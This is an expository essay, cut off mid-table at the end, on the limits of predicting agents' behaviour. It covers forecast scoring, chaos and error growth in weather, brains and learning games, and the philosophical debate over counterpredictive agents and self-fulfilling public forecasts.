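# How far ahead the behaviour of other agents can be predicted

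## What it means to predict an agent, and how success is scored

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Predicting an agent means stating, before it acts, what it will do or how likely it is to do it. Banks make such predictions about borrowers, judges about defendants and landlords about tenants. People have argued over how well this can be done at least since Cicero wrote *On Divination* in 44 BCE (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). Much of the argument today is about how accurate forecasts are, what they should be compared with, and how fast they get worse as the horizon grows. The horizon is the time, or the number of steps, between a prediction and the behaviour it concerns.

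A shop owner might want to know what the rival across the street will charge next month, whether it will still be competing on low prices in five years, and whether it will exist in twenty. These questions are about different kinds of thing as well as different times, and the difficulty of answering them does not simply rise with the distance into the future.

### Acts, habits, results and averages

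A rival's price next month is a single act, and it can often be predicted without knowing anything about the rival. Montag and Villar (2026), in *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.*, studied the individual price records behind the US Consumer Price Index. In the year before the pandemic, about 10% of prices in the median product category changed in a given month, leaving out temporary sales. A forecast of "the same as this month" would therefore have been right about nine times in ten.

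No single act settles whether the rival is still a low-price shop in five years. That is a question about the frequency of an act: how often it undercuts its neighbours. Psychologists learned the difference the hard way. For a study published in 1934, Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and virtually every hotel and restaurant served them. When LaPiere later wrote to the same places asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, almost all the replies were refusals. More failures of this sort followed, and by the late 1960s some psychologists were ready to drop the idea that attitudes guide behaviour. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, trace the trouble to a mismatch of levels. Researchers had measured a general attitude and then tested it against one specific act. General attitudes correlate well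 with patterns of behaviour over many acts, while predicting one act takes a measure of the person's attitude to that very act. (LaPiere's critics also pointed out that whoever answered the letter may not have been whoever stood at the front desk. An organisation is an awkward sort of agent.)

Patterns are easier to predict than single actions. If a firm has a 10% chance of changing its price in any month, independently of other months, someone who knows only this cannot say whether it will change its price in March. Over ten years, though, the firm will make 12 changes on average, and between 6 and 18 about 95% of the time.

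Survival is different again because the firm influences it but does not control it. It also depends on customers, lenders and competitors. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) found that 45% of the exits of listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009 were mergers and acquisitions, and 4.5% were bankruptcies. Predicting that a company will "survive" therefore means, in large part, predicting what another company's board will do. The forecaster also has to decide beforehand whether a company that is bought counts as having survived.

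The remaining target is the average over many agents, which can be forecast well. In March 1994, 569,419 business establishments (single places of business) opened in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), 49.6% of them were still operating after five years and 33.6% after ten. For private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013, the Bureau gives 50.6% and 34.7%. The two groups started nineteen years apart and the later group's first ten years included a pandemic, yet the survival rates differ by only about one percentage point. An investor with stakes in a thousand new shops could use these rates to plan, but they are almost no help in predicting whether a particular shop will survive.

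Averaging over many agents cancels out what is peculiar to each one, but not what they have in common. If a thousand firms each have a 10% chance of changing their price this month, and they decide independently, about 100 will do so, give or take 20. But firms do not decide independently when the same shock hits all of them. As inflation rose, the monthly share of prices changing climbed to slightly above 20% in early 2022, so a forecaster relying on the old average would have predicted only about half the changes that occurred.

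### Predictable compared with what

An accuracy figure on its own is close to meaningless. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that 55% accuracy is strikingly good for predicting the direction of a stock from its past returns, but would be a sign of a serious mistake in predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the sun and planets. Before asking whether an agent is predictable, one therefore has to specify the horizon, the level of detail, the information the forecaster may use and the baseline, which is the simple rule a forecast has to beat.

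The horizon matters even when nothing about the agent changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the standard formula for accumulating risk: if an event has probability *f* in each period, independently, its probability of happening at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. For a firm with a 10% monthly chance of changing its price, that comes to 72% over a year. The rule "no change" is right 90% of the time at one month and 28% of the time at twelve. (Real firms differ a good deal in how often they reprice, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

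More detailed predictions are harder to make. Predicting whether a price will change is easier than predicting which direction it will go, and either is easier than predicting the new price to the cent. Researchers nevertheless do not always keep these levels of detail separate. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) mentions a model that its makers credited with "high accuracy" at predicting viral tweets. The model only had to predict whether a tweet would pass a certain number of retweets, and a naive baseline also did extremely well at that.

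Martin and colleagues also distinguish forecasts made before a process begins from those made after seeing its early stages, which they call peeking. A film's opening weekend is very informative about its total takings, but it can't help a studio decide which film to make. Peeking also changes forecasts of business survival. An establishment that opened in March 1994 had a 20% chance of reaching twenty years, but one that had already lasted five had a 41% chance. The later forecaster knows no more about business and has only waited while half the establishments closed. Knowing an establishment's industry also changes the forecast. Among those opened in 2013, 24.5% in mining survived ten years, compared with 50.5% in farming, forestry, fishing and hunting.

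### Scoring a probability

Most serious forecasts of behaviour are probabilities, and one outcome can hardly prove a probability wrong. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) to give weather forecasters no reason to misstate their honest opinion. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% every time. Brier's original version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and need halving before comparison with modern ones.

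Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a price cut is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while rounding up to 100% gives a worse expected score of 0.30.

In Brier's worked example, a forecaster makes ten forecasts of rain, and it rains three times. The forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The forecaster removed a little over half of the baseline's error. "Skill" means this improvement over a stated baseline.

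The constant 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. It rained on 30% of the days given a 30% chance. But the forecast doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score to measure these two abilities separately, with one term for calibration and another, resolution, for how well the forecaster can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Always forecasting the usual frequency gives a perfect score for calibration and zero for resolution.

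Rare events make it easy to look good. Tetlock and colleagues went back to long-range forecasts, collected in 1988 and 1997, about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over the 25-year horizon the answer was yes for 5 questions out of 42, or 12%. A forecaster who gave a probability of zero every time would have been right on 88% of the questions, with a Brier score of 0.119, less than half the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. This forecaster would also have missed every single case that anyone cared about. Always saying 12% scores 0.105, so measured against the usual frequency the "no change" forecaster has negative skill. For an event that happens once in a hundred cases, "no change" scores 0.01, which looks superb and still contains no warning of anything. (The 12% baseline is a demanding one, since nobody in 1988 could have known the frequency in advance.)

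Comparing horizons can mislead in the same way. The table shows how a forecaster would score on the establishments of March 1994 by giving each the same chance of survival, equal to the share that survived.

| Years after opening | Share still open | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 49.6% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 33.6% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 20.3% | 0.16 |

On raw scores, the twenty-year forecast is as good as the one-year forecast, and both are better than the five-year one. The twenty-year forecast scores well because most of the shops have closed by then, which makes "probably closed" an easy prediction that requires no foresight. To measure how fast predictive skill declines, one has to compare forecasts with a separate baseline at each horizon.

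For quantities, such as a firm's sales or a pupil's grades, researchers often report holdout R². They fit a model on one set of cases and test it on another, because a flexible enough model can fit random variation in the training cases. To compute the score, they divide the model's average squared error on the new cases by the average squared error from predicting the training average for every new case, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than that average, and a negative score means it did worse. Modest scores can look a little better than they are. A holdout R² of 0.20 means the squared error is a fifth lower, but the typical error in the original units is only about 11% lower.

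### Why forecasts miss

Lundberg and colleagues distinguish two causes of a poor score, irreducible error and learning error. Among shops that look identical in the available data (same trade, size, town and age), some will last five years and others will not. No forecast based on those data can distinguish them, and the error that comes from this spread is the irreducible error. The best possible forecast is the true average for the group. The forecaster usually has to estimate that average, and the error from estimating it badly is the learning error.

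The irreducible part and the learning part add up exactly to the expected Brier score. If 60% of these look-alike shops survive and the forecaster gives each a 70% chance, the irreducible part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the learning part is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The total is 0.25, the same as always saying 50%, although the forecaster was only ten percentage points off. Knowing the group's true survival rate would have improved the score by only 0.01.

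"Irreducible" is slightly misleading, because it means irreducible with a given set of information and doesn't imply that nature is random. Lundberg and colleagues list three sources of irreducible error: events after the data end, facts nobody recorded, and facts recorded too crudely. For the rival shop, these might be an illness next spring, a loan from a brother-in-law, and a location that the file describes only as "good". Recording the loan would lower the irreducible error, but today's file can't include an illness that hasn't happened yet, and a longer horizon leaves more time for such events.

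This is also why "more data" is ambiguous. Adding more shops to the file reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error. More facts about each shop reduce the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow over a million kinds of shop, which is more than the number of establishments that opened in March 1994.

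Fudenberg and colleagues found a way to measure how much prediction error is irreducible when data are plentiful. If many people face exactly the same choice, their average response is close to the best possible forecast, and the error that remains approximates the irreducible error. They define a theory's completeness as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that it delivers. If the naive rule has an error of 0.25, the best possible forecast 0.20 and the theory 0.21, the theory is 80% complete, even if an error of 0.21 looks high. The method needs many observations of each situation, which can be collected in laboratories but are mostly unavailable for firms and governments.

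### What theory, experiments and records can each show

Mathematical arguments can establish limits on prediction that no method can exceed, as long as their assumptions hold. Those limits can depend heavily on the assumptions, as Martin and colleagues showed by simulating how posts spread through a network like Twitter. Good prediction was possible with complete knowledge of the system and posts of uniform quality. Slight errors in the estimates of quality, or slight differences in quality between posts, substantially reduced the best achievable accuracy.

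Experiments can isolate causes because the researcher decides what the subjects know and changes one thing at a time. The researcher also decides which choices to offer, and this affects the result. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the completeness of the same theory varied with the games and lotteries in the experiment.

Records of real forecasts and real conduct show how well prediction works in the world, including the complications an experimenter would have removed. Their drawback is that events happen only once. The five positive answers among the 42 nuclear questions come from the decisions of three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and one different decision by Pakistan would have changed the score of every forecaster in the study.

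## How small errors grow in people and groups

The errors discussed so far come from facts missing from the data and from events after the data end. Even with complete data, no outside surprises and perfect knowledge of the rules, some error would remain because every measurement is slightly off. In many systems this error stays small, but in a chaotic system it grows by a roughly constant factor in each period until the forecast is worthless.

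### A formula for the horizon

Suppose the forecaster's error at the start is δ₀ and it grows exponentially at a rate λ, so that after a time *t* it has reached δ₀e^(λ*t*). The forecast stays useful until the error passes some tolerance Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

*Predictability*, a review of the mathematics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, gives the standard estimate of how far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast: T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), where δ₀ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecast can tolerate, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small errors grow. The errors double in a time of about 0.69/λ. λ is a property of the system, so better instruments do not change it. Δ depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who wants to know whether it will rain in the county can accept a larger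 error than someone who wants to know when it will rain in the garden. Better measurement reduces only δ₀, and halving it adds one doubling time to the horizon, however small the error was already. If errors double every day, extending a ten-day forecast to twenty days takes measurements about a thousand times more accurate, and extending it to thirty days takes a millionfold improvement.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. Suppose the ball arrives *d* centimetres to one side of where the forecaster expected. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a surface tilted by at least *d*/2 radians from the expected angle. Reflection doubles that, so the ball leaves at least *d* radians off course and is at least 5*d* centimetres off after travelling the 5 cm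 to the next disk. The error grows at least fivefold per bounce, which makes λ about 1.6 per bounce. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) becomes 2.4 cm. A forecaster who expected the ball to strike the middle of a disk then can't say whether it will hit the disk at all.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
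|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above and extends the prediction by 4.3 bounces. More rows would not be useful, because at that scale quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

And yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger's explanation is that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the disks. They don't need to predict twelve bounces because they avoid the part of the table where it would matter. (What such ceilings mean for a superintelligence, Heninger's reason for choosing the example, is a separate question.)

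### Why one growth rate is not enough

The weather is the best-studied chaotic system that people try to forecast. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, simulations do worse than a guess from the local historical climate. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that the errors of several AI weather models double every 33 to 37 hours. At that rate, starting data ten times as accurate would extend forecasts by a little under five days. This agrees quite well with a 2019 estimate that such an improvement would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

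*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report. The report found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and others extrapolated the limit from that rate. Later simulations put it at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim took the weather of 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions of an AI model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched what had happened. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill lasted to 33 days. When they fed the same starting conditions to a different model, the improvement peaked at only 21%, which means much of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's faults. The experiment shows that a model can track the weather for a month from the right starting conditions,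 but nobody knows how to find those conditions in advance.

The formula also assumes that large and small errors grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, small errors grow faster. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* therefore replaces the constant λ with a rate that depends on the size of the error, and adds up the time the error takes to pass through each size. Using a λ measured on tiny errors in the simple formula gives too short a horizon, while using one measured on large errors overstates the benefit of better instruments, because each further halving of the error adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added a day, the next half a day and the next a quarter, and so on, greater precision could never add more than two days in total. This is the "butterfly effect" in its strict sense, and it puts a hard limit on how far ahead the weather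 can be forecast.

AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the explosive growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast processes, and argue that the omission is also why the models forecast so well. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on complete data reproduced the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained only on the slow variables at coarse intervals. They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time had skill for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the toy one, because the one-hour version also takes 24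 times as many steps, each with its own error. If people are like the atmosphere in this respect, a forecaster might predict their large-scale behaviour better by ignoring most of what goes on inside them.

Boffetta and colleagues give another reason why chaos in one part of a system need not spoil forecasts of the rest. In their example, a small asteroid moves chaotically around two planets, and its gravity pulls on them very slightly. The asteroid soon becomes completely unpredictable, but from then on its pulls act like random nudges that mostly cancel, so astronomers can forecast the planets for a very long time. The formula still gives the planets the same short horizon as the asteroid, because strictly speaking all three form a single chaotic system. In a simple model of such a system, the error in the slow part (here, the planets) grows only with the square root of time. The horizon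 is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the strength of the coupling, so halving the coupling makes the horizon four times as long. A person's passing thoughts may affect where the person lives in roughly this way, though nobody has measured the coupling.

### Brains, habits and traffic

*Chaos in Humans* (2023), which Heninger co-wrote for the research group AI Impacts, collects evidence of chaos in people at every scale from molecules to societies. The evidence is best at small scales. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, derived from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre, can produce steady, rhythmic or chaotic activity. The fibre itself behaves similarly, although some of the experimental stimulation was far from natural. In coupled neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

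One of the more convincing experiments tested the retinas of salamanders and people. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeats only every second flash, and above twelve, every fourth. Above fifteen, it becomes chaotic, and people describe the light as flickering. Repeated doubling of this kind is a well-known route into chaos, so the result is unlikely to be just noise. In another experiment, the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells normally fired chaotically, but it switched to a regular rhythm when the rabbit met a smell it had learned.

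The evidence is much less clear for the whole brain. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) show chaos or certain kinds of noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. By the horizon formula, a millionfold better measurement would extend the prediction by 20 doublings, or six to ten seconds. But this horizon is for electrical activity during a seizure, when people aren't making decisions such as what price to set or whether to repay a loan.

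There is good evidence that brain tissue can behave chaotically, but only weak evidence on whether this makes conduct unpredictable. A stray molecule can change what a shopkeeper does next month only if the disturbance grows at every level between molecule and behaviour. AI Impacts considers this likely in some parts of the brain in some circumstances, but admits that it is hard to demonstrate. The growth would stop at any level that averaged out the disturbances below it. Computers have such a level by design, because each bit is either 0 or 1 and small fluctuations in voltage don't accumulate. AI Impacts argues that brains have no level that is always stable in this way. Its account of the brain largely follows a 2003 review, supplemented with later studies.

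Unlike pinballs, people also correct their own deviations. Suppose someone usually goes to bed at eleven, random events shift their bedtime by about 30 minutes on a typical night, and habit removes half of any deviation by the following night. The typical deviation then settles at about 35 minutes, so a forecast for next year is about as accurate as one for next week. If deviations doubled every night instead, an error of one minute would exceed eight hours by the ninth night. With the habit, λ is negative, so old errors shrink and most of the forecast error comes from recent shocks.

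Rules and goals can also keep small errors from growing. A shop with fixed opening hours opens at nine whether its owner slept well or badly. A traveller who misses a train catches the next one and still gets to the wedding, so the destination is easier to predict than the route. This correction has limits, because the traveller may miss the last train, and goals can change.

AI Impacts writes little about whole societies and says it has little expertise there. Its clearest example is traffic, where flow can vary chaotically and engineers design roads to prevent this. It is sceptical of studies that report chaos in financial markets, because chaos is hard to tell from noise when so many things vary at once, and because traders would exploit any usable pattern until it disappeared.

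### Players who learn from each other

Habits damp disturbances best when the right action stays the same. In competition it often changes, because each player's best move depends on what the others have just learned. Some theorists have studied whether such players' behaviour ever becomes stable.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players learning rock–paper–scissors. Each player gradually raises the frequency of moves that do better than average against the opponent's current mix, and the equations contain no randomness. The players never reach the Nash equilibrium that game theorists would expect, in which each plays every move a third of the time and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. When ties are worth nothing, the frequencies go round in regular patterns. When ties favour one player at the other's expense,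 the frequencies can become chaotic. With a tie worth a quarter of a win, three of the five starting points for which the paper reports growth rates led to chaos, and with a tie worth half a win, four did. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that one can't tell in advance which behaviour a given start will produce.

Sato and colleagues also suggest why chaos might be common among clever opponents. If one player's learning follows a regular pattern, the other can extrapolate it and win more. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because neither leaves anything to exploit. In rock–paper–scissors both outcomes make play hard to predict, since even a player at the equilibrium picks each move at random.

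*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) models two players who each have 50 possible moves, with payoffs drawn at random and then held fixed. Each player keeps a score for every move. At each step, the old score shrinks by a fraction α, which represents forgetting, and the player adds what the move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves. The player then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to e^(β × score), so when β is large, a small advantage in score has a big effect. Galla and Farmer varied α and also varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 (one player's gain is exactly the other's loss) to 0 (the payoffs are unrelated).

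Players with short memories in nearly zero-sum games settled down. Players with long memories tended not to when their payoffs were unrelated to each other's, and their play often became chaotic, too complex to distinguish in practice from randomness. A move could have almost no chance of being played for long periods and then suddenly become a favourite. Perhaps surprisingly, pure conflict is the more stable case in this two-player model. Forgetting damps the growth of small errors, but it doesn't guarantee stability. *Coupled Replicator Equations* also reports chaos among players with fading memories.

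More players make stability harder to reach. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) extended the model in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* and calculated where learning stops settling at a single equilibrium. When payoffs are unrelated and there are very many moves, players settle only if α/β is greater than √(e(*p* − 1)), where *p* is the number of players and e is about 2.72. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten. Across all the competitive games in the model, the unstable region grows roughly with the square root of the number of players, so quadrupling the players about doubles it. Two-player zero-sum games become chaotic only as forgetting approaches zero, but with three or more players they can be chaotic even when the players forget at a moderate rate.

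It is uncertain how much of this applies to real competitors. In earlier experiments with people, which Galla and Farmer cite, estimates of α/β averaged about 0.03 and varied a good deal between games. Because this average is far below the thresholds, Galla and Farmer suggest that real learning may well take place in or near the chaotic region. But those experiments used games with only a few moves, while the thresholds are for games with very many. To simulate five players, Sanders and colleagues had to cut the number of moves to four, and the results matched their theory only roughly. Random payoffs are a more serious problem. In the model, the payoffs of neighbouring moves are unrelated, whereas a shop that charges $9.99 will earn nearly the same as if it charged $10. The model therefore leaves out the structure that people can learn in real games.

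Some features of a chaotic path can still be predicted. In the zero-sum version of rock–paper–scissors, every path gives each player the same average payoff as the Nash equilibrium, although payoffs at any given step can be well above or below it. An observer could therefore forecast the players' long-run winnings but not their moves. Heninger and Johnson say that, more generally, the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when the details are not. They add that this fails when the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, or when a system has several possible patterns of behaviour and which one it follows depends on where it starts.

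In the games studied by Sanders and colleagues, players with common interests and long memories settle into one of several equilibria, depending on where play began. Once they have settled, a forecaster can predict their behaviour very accurately by assuming it will stay the same. Before then, the forecaster may know that they will settle but have little idea which equilibrium they will reach.

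## Forecasts that change the behaviour they describe

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the behaviour it describes, because people may hear of it, or work it out for themselves, and then act differently. This effect, called reflexivity, limits prediction even where small errors do not grow. A forecaster with perfect data can still be wrong because they made the forecast. Reflexivity can also make an otherwise false forecast come true.

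### The agent who does otherwise

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices are impossible to predict however much the predictor knows. The predictor doesn't have to announce the prediction. Suppose an insurer refuses a driver collision cover because of an appalling record. The driver infers that the insurer expects another crash, takes more care, and proves the insurer wrong. In Scriven's argument, the driver doesn't even need the refusal letter, because a driver who knows what is in the insurer's file can work out what the insurer must have concluded.

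The argument requires an agent who wants to falsify predictions, which philosophers now usually call a counterpredictive agent. It has at least two options and cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between the options. It knows what information the predictor has and can work out everything that follows from that information before it has to choose. Suppose the information implied that the agent would choose option A. The agent would work this out and choose B. So the information can't have implied a true prediction. Either some of it was false or it implied nothing about the choice.

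Choosing at random would also make the agent hard to predict, but a predictor facing *n* options could still guess right one time in *n*. Duplicating the prediction removes that chance. If a successful surprise is worth *u*, duplicating the prediction is worth *u*/*n* more than choosing at random, which is half of *u* with two options and a hundredth of it with a hundred. This is one reason to have many options. In Scriven's Cold War example, a defender who puts all its antimissile missiles around one of two cities has a 37.5% chance of stopping an attack. If the attacker might strike any of five cities, the chance falls to 15%.

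One objection is that a predictor who knew everything about the agent would make a prediction that the agent could not defy. Scriven offered to test this on himself. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. An all-knowing predictor would also have to choose left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching what that predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is less than one in a thousand.

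Another objection is that an agent that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects is perfectly predictable. With two options, an onlooker could predict the agent this way, as long as the agent was not trying to evade the onlooker too. With a hundred options, knowing only that the agent will not choose A leaves ninety-nine possibilities. Scriven accepted that such choices have causes. Someone could find the causes afterwards and explain the choice exactly, even though nobody in the predictor's position could have predicted it.

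### Enough calculation for both

The following year Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that the proof relies on a hidden premise. If a predictor fails because its computer is too slow, this shows only that it needs a faster one. To show that a choice is unpredictable in principle, Scriven therefore needs a predictor with enough calculating power to finish its prediction. He also needs an avoider (their name for the counterpredictive agent) with enough power to duplicate that prediction, since otherwise it won't know what to avoid.

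Each requirement can be met separately, but they depend on each other. The avoider's calculations help determine what it will do, so the more it calculates, the more the predictor has to calculate. The avoider in turn has to reproduce whatever the predictor does. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts of calculation would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise, and they found no reason to accept it.

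Some invented numbers show how it could fail. Suppose that predicting an avoider takes twice as many steps as the avoider can perform, and that duplicating a prediction takes twice as many steps as the predictor can perform. A predictor with 2,000 steps can then predict an avoider with 1,000. An avoider with 4,000 steps can duplicate that predictor's work and evade it, but a predictor with 8,000 can predict that avoider. They can never both finish, because each would need at least twice as many steps as the other. When the predictor finishes, the avoider doesn't, so the prediction is right. When the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

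Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to accept by accident. A predictor could in principle have enough power against any given avoider, and an avoider could have enough against any given predictor. "Both could have enough" means that they could both have enough against each other, which is a different claim, though it sounds like a summary of the first two.

Giving the avoider unlimited time might rescue Scriven's argument, because the avoider could then wait to choose until it had either found the prediction or established that the predictor can't finish. But the predictor could then have unlimited time too. In that case, either both eventually finish, which is the Compatibility Premise again, or both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

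They do accept the weaker conclusion that for every possible predictor, there is some possible agent it cannot predict. Scriven wanted a single agent that no possible predictor could predict. The two claims differ in the same way as "for every number there is a larger one" and "there is a number larger than all the others". The weaker claim rules out a universal predictor, but it doesn't show that any particular person is unpredictable. Whether one agent can predict another then depends on what each of them knows and how much each can calculate. Scriven advised predictors with secret information about an opponent to save it until a lot is at stake, because acting on a prediction can reveal that the information exists.

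### When the agent sees the prediction

More computing power doesn't help a predictor that has to reveal its prediction first. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. An all-knowing computer has to record its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the bulb of the other colour. The computer's prediction is therefore always wrong, even though the circuit needs neither free will nor a model of the computer.

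An onlooker in the next room can easily predict the box, however, because anyone who knows that the computer will press blue also knows that the red bulb will light. According to Takács, Rummens and Cuypers concluded in 2010 that the computer's failure depends on three conditions: the predictor is part of the physical world, the agent learns of the prediction, and the agent acts against it. A predictor outside the universe, whose predictions had no physical effects, could predict the bulb correctly. On this view, the bulb's behaviour is fully determined, and the computer fails only because its prediction is one of the causes of what it has to predict.

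Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that nothing inside the universe could know both the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. A computer that did ought to be able to deduce what will happen at noon, including its own part in it. In Newtonian physics, a list of facts about the past does not fix the future unless it is complete, and an observer inside the universe can never establish that it is. Relativity adds a more concrete obstacle. A flash of light that starts nine million kilometres away at 11:59 reaches the box thirty seconds later. It could affect which bulb lights, but nobody beside the box at 11:59 could have known about it.

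Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the puzzle doesn't depend on knowledge. The computer might guess that its list is complete, and guess correctly. It would then have the right facts and the right laws, and the box would still make its prediction false. Dorst proposes changing what we mean by a law. If laws are summaries of everything that ever happens, in the way that a melody consists of its notes and does not produce them, then the lighting of the bulb is one of the events they summarise. A computer that calculates correctly from the right facts and still gets the bulb wrong must have had the wrong summary. Dorst accepts that this solution works only if there are not yet any facts about the future, which is a substantial assumption.

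Gijsbers, again according to Takács, traces the problem to Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite. Gijsbers argues that any agent able to run the predictor's method can defeat the predictor in the same way, even if the predictor keeps its prediction secret or is outside the universe.

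Rummens dismisses this as an artificial construction with no bearing on human beings. Takács sides with Gijsbers and concludes that no deterministic system can be predicted, which is much too strong. Turing ruled out a method that works for every program, but many programs are easy to predict. The proof also depends on programs that might run for ever, whereas people have deadlines. A diner has to stop deliberating and order before the kitchen closes, so a fast enough copy of the diner's deliberation would reveal the order in advance. This may fail if the diner spends the evening simulating the copy, which leads back to Lewis and Richardson's question of who can finish first.

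Most of this dispute is about why the prediction fails, but a forecaster mainly needs to know when it will. Ismael's answer is that a prediction can fail when the forecast is itself one of the causes of the event. Forecasters can ignore this effect when they predict tides or the winner of an Oscar, but it is large in elections and stock markets, where people act on each other's predictions. For instance, traders who exploit a published pattern can make it fade.

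### Announcing a number that comes true

Takács argues that nobody can predict their own decisions with certainty, because learning the prediction changes the brain it was about. But that change does not always alter the decision. Most people aren't trying to defy predictions, so someone who wanted paella may well order it even after hearing a friend predict it. A public forecast can therefore be right if the forecaster allows for people's reactions to it.

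Two papers from 1954 asked when this is possible: Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and another by Herbert Simon, who applied the idea to elections. Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast *p* of a candidate's share of the vote, and some supporters stay at home if the candidate looks safe. The share that the candidate then receives is

*s*(*p*) = 0.60 − 0.20*p*

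If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 48% and loses a two-way race. To make a forecast that comes true, the pollster has to announce a *p* for which *s*(*p*) = *p*. Here 1.2*p* = 0.60, so *p* is 50%. A public forecast that comes true after people have reacted to it is called a self-consistent forecast. It differs from how people would have voted without a poll.

A self-consistent forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result. The proof is short. Consider the gap *s*(*p*) − *p*. At a forecast of 0% the gap can't be negative, because a vote share can't be below zero. At 100% it can't be positive. If the gap changes without jumping, it has to pass through zero somewhere in between, and there the forecast equals the result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several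 numbers at once, such as the shares of five parties. (Real votes come in whole numbers, so the curve is really a staircase. If the steps are a single vote high, the best forecast may miss by a vote.)

The proof shows that such a forecast exists but does not help the pollster find it. One way is to publish a forecast, see how people react, and publish the result as the next forecast. In the example this works quickly, provided nothing else changes between polls:

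| Published forecast | Resulting share of the vote |
|---|---|
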